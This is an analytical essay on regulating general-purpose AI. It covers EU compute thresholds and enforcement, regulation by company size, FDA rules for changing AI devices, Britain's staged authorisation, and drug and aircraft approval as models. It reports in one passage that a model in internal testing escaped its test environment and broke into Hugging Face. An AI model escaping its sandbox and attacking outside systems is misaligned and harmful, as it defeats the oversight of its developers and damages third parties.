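Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the buildings that hold them. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

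A company can show that it complies by signing the Code or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. The Code resembles the harmonised standards that let a toymaker presume its product is lawful, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard creates that presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

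A model's training compute brings a company under the rules, but some of the rules concern the company's management more than the model. The Code requires providers to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that the arrangement functions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

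### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the Commission's AI Office could only discuss these duties with providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it still prefers discussions with companies.

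Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office had a pressing reason to ask, because in July a model that OpenAI was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

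Withdrawal would work on M because its provider could switch it off, but it would not work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the office's evaluation unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

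The July break-in also exposed a problem with the trigger. The chapter's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before that. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in internal testing. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, calls this a structural gap that leaves it unclear whether duties such as safety testing applied.

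The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by counting a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service it sells, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model under test might meet neither condition. Product law could safely apply only from the point of sale because a prototype, such as a toymaker's, rarely hurts anyone outside the workshop.

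### Where compute misleads

The threshold works only if training compute is a reasonably good indicator of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that this link is already weakening. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. That same month OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

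Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model trained on a large model's answers acquires much of its ability with far less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned open-weight models on about 800,000 such answers, and that the version with 32 billion parameters performed about as well as o1-mini. Even if each answer had run to 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken only 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a twentieth of the lowest figure at which the Commission would treat a modifier as a provider. A 32-billion-parameter model would need more than 50 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10^25 FLOP.

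Early advocates of compute thresholds assumed that pretraining used about 99% of a model's training computation, but by 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training's share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. The EU's count includes post-training, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in capability.

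The count excludes computation at the time of use. By the same approximation as before, M needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If the provider lets it reason for a million tokens before answering, it needs a thousand times as much and will often do better on hard problems. Its training compute stays at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP either way. In a talk, an OpenAI researcher compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That was the company's own claim, and the true figure must vary enormously by task, but a much smaller gain would still make a training-compute threshold unreliable as a measure of capability.

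Training costs also fall. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and with the same chips and efficiency as M's, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. If the price halved, a 10^26 model would cost $70 million, and SB 1047 would no longer cover it because of the bill's $100 million floor. The EU has no cost floor, so the same fall in price would bring more and smaller companies under its rules. A threshold fixed in law will therefore come to cover more or fewer models unless someone keeps adjusting it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and requires the Commission to change it when technology makes that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

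Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that anyone writing a counting rule must answer. Should a failed run count twice if the developer restarts it from an earlier point? How should the rule treat a model that keeps learning after release? If a covered model designs a cheaper architecture, is a new model built on that architecture also covered? American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

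Still, compute is the only property of a model that a provider knows, at least roughly, before the model exists. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but keeps it because a single number is easy to estimate. That is a good reason to use compute to decide which companies must report to a regulator, but not which models are safe.

### Sorting by capability

The obvious remedy is to regulate what a model can do. A law might cover any model, whatever its size, that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such a rule would cover distilled, cheap and open-weight models, and it would not go out of date when chips got cheaper.

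However, the law has to specify who must test for the ability. If every developer must, the burden falls on thousands of small companies whose models could not help anyone make a weapon. If only some must, the law needs another trigger to select them, which is likely to be compute or company size again. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that some of these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

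Their strongest objection is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has an incentive not to look. Society relies heavily on these companies to learn what their models can do, so a rule that discourages testing could be worse than no rule. The problem is smaller if the duty to test comes first and depends on something other than what the developer finds. A discovery then adds to the obligations the company already has.

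### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the developer instead of the model. Their illustrative clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and such companies change much more slowly than their products.

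They compare AI with finance. Drug law focuses on the product, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through something the company does next. A safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms by size and other features of the firm. They argue that an AI provider is more like the bank, because a bad update or a successful attack could reach hundreds of millions of users at once. The financial sense of systemic risk, which is mostly missing from the EU's definition, fits this danger rather well.

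Regulating the company also removes the need to decide when a model is new. Under a rule based on models, M's provider must work out each month whether its latest version requires a fresh disclosure. If the rule applied to the company instead, the provider could report at regular intervals on every model it trains, stores or sells, and in between whenever it makes a decision likely to bring a big jump in ability. Such a rule could also cover things not tied to a single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method, sabotage by an employee, or a model that the company runs only for itself, and it would have applied from the start to the model that broke into Hugging Face.

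A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and an attempt would be conspicuous because there are so few companies at the frontier. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they recommend strengthening critical infrastructure instead. They maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

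### Combined tests

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing based on both compute and company size. Quartz reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety frameworks, had already combined compute and revenue thresholds for its heaviest duties.

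The money condition solves the problem of falling costs, since a university or start-up that crosses 10^25 cheaply stays outside. The compute condition keeps out large companies that only build narrow tools. But a model must meet both conditions, so each one's blind spot survives. Four invented cases show the difference:

| Case | More than 10^25 FLOP | Dangerous capability | Company spends over $1 billion | Anthropic's test |
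|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, from a provider that spends $3 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered if tests find the ability | Covered | Covered |
| A small model that the same provider distils from M, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered, unless it counts as part of M | Covered if tests find the ability | Covered | Not covered |
| An open-weight model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, from a start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $200 million | Covered | Covered if tests find the ability | Not covered | Not covered |
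| The start-up's model after three people have fine-tuned it to remove its refusals | Not covered as a new model | Covered if anyone tests it | Not covered | Not covered |

The problem in the second row could be fixed by drafting the rule differently. The Commission's broad idea of a model's life cycle may already cover small models that a provider makes from its own large ones. An American law could do the same, or it could apply to every model of a company that has trained one above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the second option a sensible intermediate step.

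The third row reflects Anthropic's choice of a test that would cover Anthropic itself but spare smaller rivals the cost of independent evaluation. There are good reasons for this, but a start-up could then publish the weights of a very capable model without any outside check, and the exemption would extend to everyone who downloaded it. The EU makes the opposite choice and applies its systemic-risk duties to a free open-weight model above 10^25 just as it does to M.

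No trigger does much to regulate the three people in the last row, who spend almost nothing and have no product to register. A regulator would probably learn of their model only after someone had used it. The start-up that published the weights is easier to find, but any duty to test the model for what others might make of it has to apply before publication, while the start-up still holds the only copy.

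## Medical-device approval and products that change after approval

American medical-device law has the most developed procedure for deciding whether software is fit to sell. Since the 1990s the FDA has authorised programs that analyse medical images, and since 2020 it has let some makers change their software after approval without applying again. But each approval covers one version of a product with a stated medical purpose. M has no such purpose, and each version lasts only a month.

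### Classes and routes to market

American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body without acting as a drug does. The FDA infers the maker's intention mainly from labels and advertising, though it may also look at the design. A wristband that counts steps is not a medical device if its maker sells it for fitness, but it becomes one if the maker advertises it for detecting Parkinson's disease.

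The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines which route a maker takes to market. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, follow general rules on labelling and manufacturing, and most can start selling without a review. Class II devices, which include infusion pumps and most software for reading scans, must also meet rules for their type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as heart valves.

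| Route | Devices it suits | What the maker must show | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II devices that resemble an earlier one | The device has the same intended use as a device already lawfully on the market, and is as safe and effective; any new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness | Clears it |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special rules for the type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Creates a new device type, which later makers can cite in a 510(k) |
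| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Approves it |

More than 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to a letter from the American Hospital Association to the FDA (AHA, 2025). The route is relatively quick because the maker only has to match an earlier device, called the predicate. The FDA may have cleared that predicate because it matched a still older device, so small differences can accumulate over several generations.

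After clearance, the maker decides whether each change needs a new 510(k). It does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. Otherwise the maker records its reasoning and proceeds. For a Class III device, the maker must ask the FDA to approve a supplement to its application before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. These rules suit a pump that its maker redesigns every few years. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that the FDA built its frameworks for static devices. Software that learns from examples can improve each time its maker retrains it, but each retraining may also change its results enough to require another application.

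### Planning the changes in advance

The FDA handles devices that change after approval through the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA accepts it, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. The agency accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. Congress wrote the plans into law at the end of 2022.

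Suppose a firm sells a tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan would have three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The firm lists the changes it intends to make. It will retrain the tool on new scans every six months and extend it to a third brand of scanner.
- **Modification protocol.** The firm states where the new scans will come from, who will label them, how it will retrain the tool, what test each version must pass and how it will release the update. For example, it might keep 400 scans with confirmed bleeding out of the training data, and require the 95% confidence interval for the share detected to lie wholly above 90%. A version that finds 376 of the 400 scores 94%, with an interval that starts at about 91%, so it passes. A second test limits false alarms.
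- **Impact assessment.** The firm weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls them. Training on the third brand might make the tool worse on the other two, so the protocol tests each brand separately.

The firm cannot release a version that fails. It also has to replace its test scans from time to time, because a firm that tries twenty versions on the same set may find one that passes by luck. If it wants the tool to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application, because that is a new use. To prevent gradual slippage, Congress requires a rival that cites the tool as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the firm changed later under its plan.

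The plan works because the firm owns the tool, decides when to retrain it and can check every answer against a confirmed diagnosis. Such plans still take money and expertise to prepare. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on competition in healthcare AI, argues that the FDA's approach to adaptive software favours vendors that already know how to handle regulation and speeds up consolidation among device makers.

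### A device built on someone else's model

Suppose a company builds an app on another company's AI model that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or rest. The FDA would very probably treat the app as a device. The company cannot describe the planned modifications to the model, because the model's provider makes them and may not say what they are. It can write a protocol and run the same test conversations on each new version, but it can hardly assess the impact of a change it cannot describe. If the provider moves every customer to a new version at once, patients will be using a changed device before the company has finished testing it.

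The company could insist on a contract that keeps one version of M available for, say, two years. That would restore the fixed product that device law was written for, but the company would miss two years of improvements and possibly security fixes. M's provider might also refuse, since keeping old versions running for a few medical customers costs money. The EU treats M's monthly versions as a single model, but a device regulator can't easily do the same because the test results in an application come from a particular version.

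In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Covington reports that the agency would still require the device maker to evaluate the finished product, whoever made the underlying model. The FDA asks for ideas on contracts and technical controls that would help device makers detect and respond to model updates. It also suggests voluntary "master files", in which a model's provider could give the FDA confidential information about the model. The device maker could then cite the file, with the provider's permission, without seeing its contents.

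MedTech Dive, a trade publication, quotes a lawyer who compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe in a master file without telling the drug company. Master files would help keep M's recipe secret, but that recipe changes far more often than a capsule's. The provider would have to update the file every month, and the FDA would have to read it each time. Another lawyer expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change.

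### When results change and the software does not

A device can also get worse without anyone altering it, because the patients, the equipment or the way staff use it have changed. This is called drift. Suppose the head-scan tool finds 94% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. In an emergency department where one scan in ten shows bleeding, 1,000 scans produce 94 true alarms and 90 false ones. If the hospital then starts using the tool on routine scans, where one in fifty shows bleeding, 1,000 scans produce about 19 true alarms and 98 false ones. The share of correct alarms falls from about half to a sixth, and doctors may start ignoring the alarms.

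The head-scan example weakens an argument device makers made to the FDA in 2025. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they considered the existing controls on devices already in use to be sufficient. According to MedTech Dive, one trade group said that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk than models that keep learning and may not need monitoring after sale. The head-scan tool is locked, yet its alarms became much less useful. Incident reports would not necessarily reveal the problem, because accuracy can slip without any single event going wrong. The AHA raised this gap in its letter.

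Hospitals agree that devices need monitoring but want manufacturers to do it. Provider groups made a similar argument about generative AI in October 2026, saying that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But the hospital knows what happened to the patient afterwards, which the manufacturer often does not. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, argued instead that each hospital should test locally. The expert's example was the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alert system, which showed that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results on another hospital's patients.

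Many hospitals can't test AI well themselves. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked its accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had checked it for bias.

Monitoring the symptom app would be harder still. If its advice got worse in March, the company would have to work out whether patients had begun asking different questions or M's provider had changed the model. It could find out by running old conversations through both versions of M, if the old version was still available.

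### Open-ended answers and no earlier device

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. None used generative AI, which includes large language models. The agency had given a few generative tools its "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers but doesn't permit sale. It had also admitted some to a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use before their products are authorised. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

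The first company to seek authorisation for a device like the symptom app will have trouble finding a predicate. Earlier symptom checkers may have had the same purpose, but software that composes its own answers raises new safety questions, which rules out the 510(k) route. The company would probably have to use De Novo, paying for the studies and helping the FDA work out the special rules. Its rivals could then cite its device as their predicate. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who says companies are holding back because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

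Testing is also harder because the symptom app can produce any text, whereas the head-scan tool either flags a scan or does not. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the app gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If it finds no dangerous answers, it needs about 3,000 test conversations, since the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Repeating the test for each monthly version of M takes 36,000 conversations a year. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each one, that takes 3,000 hours a year, and the results apply only to patients who talk like those in the test.

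The FDA acknowledges in its paper that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so it suggests a competency assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test a device against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. The agency would expect more of riskier devices, judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious a wrong answer would be. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

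Bakul Patel of Google and the health-policy scholar David Blumenthal had proposed a similar approach in March 2026. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they called present device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative AI and recommended regular assessments and supervised practice like those for clinicians. Their approach fits the range of a model's abilities better than a single accuracy test does. But examiners can draw wide conclusions from a doctor's exam because they know roughly how different parts of human knowledge are related, and because the same doctor will still be practicing the next month. A model may pass a difficult test and fail an easy question, and M's provider will soon replace the version that passed.

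The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA's paper sets no policy, and Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency has not said whether its ideas would fit within its existing legal powers.

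### Chatbots that claim no medical purpose

These rules apply only if the maker intends a medical use. A person who asks M's public chatbot about chest pain may get the same answer as a patient using the symptom app. The app company needs FDA authorisation, but M's provider, which sells a general assistant, does not. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. Yet in one study, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health.

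Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should act against ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, as an unregulated device. Martin looks past the company's disclaimers, much as the EU's draft guidelines do, and concludes that the service's real intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. The argument is stronger for a product with "health" in its name than for M's chatbot, a general-purpose product that also answers questions about chest pain.

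In letters to Congress in April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, argued for changing the test so that a product's function decides its legal status. *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care* describes this as closing a loophole for companies that say their products are not for medical use. According to Medical Economics, the AMA also asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness, with FDA review for any tool that does so. Regulators could check compliance with such a rule by talking to the chatbot, and a company could not avoid the rule with a disclaimer.

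The rule's weakness is that M can perform almost any function that consists of words. If giving medical advice made a product a device, M's provider would have to bring each monthly version to the FDA, even though most customers use it for other work. The provider could instead train M to refuse medical questions, but then people who cannot see a doctor would lose advice that is often useful. Limiting the rule to diagnosis and treatment would help, but in conversation a diagnosis is hard to distinguish from general information. A chatbot that tells a sleepless user "this sounds like depression" has arguably made a diagnosis, while one that lists the symptoms of depression perhaps has not, though the user may reach the same conclusion.

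In October the AMA also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine and published a separate framework for AI that takes over clinical functions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the AMA's principle, under which an AI system would gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The AMA would authorise a system for a defined clinical task, such as renewing prescriptions, but would not license it to practise medicine.

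The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, would license the company instead. Its model state law would allow fully autonomous AI to diagnose and prescribe. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn statement. The institute says regulation should not protect the economic interests of the traditional health professions, and the AMA's members do have such interests. But a regulator that approves a single task can test how well the AI does it, while the automatic licence would let a company treat patients before any official had examined its evidence.

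### Learner plates for medical AI

In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, recommended replacing the single approval of new AI models with authorisation in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to the L-plates that learner drivers display on their cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed safely in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product stayed in service.

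HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission expects it to become impractical to identify and check all changes before sale. The commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, much as the FDA does with its predetermined change control plans. It also found that many makers of medical software declare their own products Class I, the lowest British risk class, so regulators know little about the risks.

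There is a strong case for using the staged approach with open-ended systems. If nobody can test every answer in a laboratory, the next best evidence comes from real patients, and supervision limits the harm while doctors collect that evidence. The approach could also give patients earlier access to useful tools, because companies would not have to prove everything before the first hospital could start using them.

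Staged authorisation does not settle how to treat updates. A learner driver who passes the test remains the same person, but M's provider may replace the fully authorised version within weeks. If every new version had to return to supervised use, the symptom app would never leave it. If none did, the evidence from the supervised period would come from a model that patients no longer used. A workable rule would have to specify how large a change sends a product back to supervised use, a judgement that device makers already find difficult.

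The commission expects the first deployments to be at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. These are likely to be well-staffed hospitals, and a tool that works there may do worse in a small clinic with nobody to catch its mistakes. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale. HRA (2026), the British authority that oversees health research, asked for clearer rules on when work with AI counts as research. This matters for staged use because patients whose care supplies the evidence may need the protections of a research study, such as informed consent. The government had yet to respond formally when the commission published its report.

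### A separate track for academic hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices, and that three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

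The argument for treating teaching hospitals separately is that they can train a model on their own patients' data, check the results every day and correct the model when it drifts. The developers and users work in the same institution, which mostly removes the dispute over who should monitor the tool. Making a hospital file a commercial application for every retraining would discourage it from keeping the model up to date.

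However, the hospital would be judging its own work, so any framework would need an outside check, perhaps regular audits or published results. The plan would also do little for the many small hospitals that buy their software and rely on the vendor's assurances. If a teaching hospital shared its sepsis alert with ten rural clinics, the clinics would serve different patients and lack the hospital's data scientists, so the case for lighter rules would no longer hold. The same problem arises inside the teaching hospital if its engineers build their tool on M, because they cannot control when M's provider changes the model.

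## Drug trials and aircraft certification as models for approving AI before release

People who want the government to license AI usually have in mind the rules for new drugs and aircraft designs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), calls such schemes "approval regulation". Under them, a company may not sell a product, and sometimes may not develop it, until a regulator has accepted experiments showing that it is safe. Most medical devices face looser rules and reach the American market because they resemble an earlier device.

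### How a drug gets approved

In 1937 S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. As *Certified Safe* recounts, it took another disaster, the birth defects caused by thalidomide, for Congress to lengthen the deadline in 1962 and require trials of whether a drug works.

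A company now starts with laboratory and animal studies of dosing and toxicity. It then asks the FDA for permission to give the drug to people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and look for a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials include up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that the drug works. In Phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. Ideally, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. FDA reviewers then take six to ten months to reach a decision. The company has to prove its case, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear.

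Before a Phase 3 trial starts, the company names its primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as deaths within a year. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A company that could pick its endpoint after seeing the results would therefore usually find a success to report.

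Trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, so the FDA monitors drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### How an aircraft gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, the factory and each aircraft separately. For the design, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply, called the certification basis. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, by loading the wings on the ground or by flying prototypes in extreme conditions. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its factory can build the same aircraft every time. Each aircraft also needs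 its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly.

After an aircraft accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates the cause and recommends changes. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, an order that every operator of that aircraft type must follow. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a period with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but the long-run record is still very good.

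Aircraft certification has failed when a manufacturer presented a new design as a modest change to an old one. In 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the second, the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months.

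### From algorithms to frontier models

In a 2017 article called "An FDA for Algorithms", the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe. He argued that lawsuits and prosecutions after the fact would not be enough to deal with the harms that complex algorithms cause. Tutt wrote before ChatGPT, when most algorithms did one job, so his agency could have checked whether a particular algorithm did its job safely.

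In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, published a study of the FDA's lessons for AI. The institute attributed much of the agency's power to its control over market entry, because companies produce evidence when they cannot sell without it. It also concluded that FDA-style rules suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

*Certified Safe*, from the same year, takes most of its scheme from aviation. It argues that approval could work for frontier models because few companies can afford to train them and those companies all follow much the same steps. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for an agency like the FAA. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. In October 2026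 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also called for approval before release.

OpenAI published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. It would require a test before release but would not let the government block the release, so it is a disclosure rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes the plan for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or who would do the assessing, even though the rest of the plan depends on these details.

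### Two schemes, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* and the framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay both borrow from aviation, but they put their checkpoints in different places.

| Stage | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | If the planned computation exceeds a large threshold, the provider needs a training authorisation covering the model's details, a timetable, expected capabilities and security | No permission needed, but the provider must publish a safety framework and run a security programme |
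| Training | The regulator monitors the run and lists the requirements for release; the provider plans experiments to meet each one | The security programme continues |
| Tests before release | The provider runs the experiments and the regulator checks them against the list | The provider tests for four catastrophic risks and publishes the results |
| Release | The regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions of use | No approval needed, but an agency can act if it finds a violation |
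| Use inside the company | Use without approval breaks the rules | Risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones |
| After release | The provider follows instructions for continued safety | Risk reports every six months, reviews by an independent evaluator, and serious incidents reported within 15 days |

The first column of rules closely follows the aircraft type certificate, including its jointly written certification basis. It adds a checkpoint before training mainly because a model's weights can be stolen. Anyone who steals them is effectively in the same position as if they had trained the model, even if the provider never released it.

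Anthropic's framework is looser than its comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA certifies it, but a provider could release a model like M without approval, leaving the agency to object. The agency could act if the provider had not published the required documents, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the provider fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court to do this, and another would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

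These options move the burden of proof from the company, which carries it in drug law, to the government. Anthropic offers them as safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and says lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later. It also concedes that no mature industry of independent evaluators exists yet. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. But the evaluator reviews the provider's latest risk report, so with six months between reports, M could go through six versions before anyone outside the company assessed the risks again.

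### Safe for what?

A drug trial's endpoint depends on the disease, and so does the acceptable risk. Doctors tolerate severe side effects from a cancer drug that they would not tolerate from a headache pill, and the patients who face those side effects are also the ones who may benefit. Aviation has the even simpler aim of getting people to their destination alive. A general-purpose AI model has no single aim like these. The same model may be safe for explaining fractions and unsafe for advising on chest pain, and no single test result would cover both uses.

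Anthropic's approach leaves out most uses and covers only four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Testers therefore know what to look for, but the standard for failure, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", is still vague. A model could also pass while giving terrible medical advice, which would remain a matter for medical device law.

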